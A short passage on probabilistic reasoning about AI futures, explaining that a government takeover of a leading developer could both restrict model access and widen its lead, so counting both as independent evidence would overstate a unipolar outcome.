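She should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a government took over the leading developer, it might both restrict access to the best model and widen the developer's lead. Treating these as two independent signs of that strength would raise the chance of a unipolar future to 93% and cut the multipolar share to about 4%. If both had the same cause, the right multipolar share might still be close to 10%.
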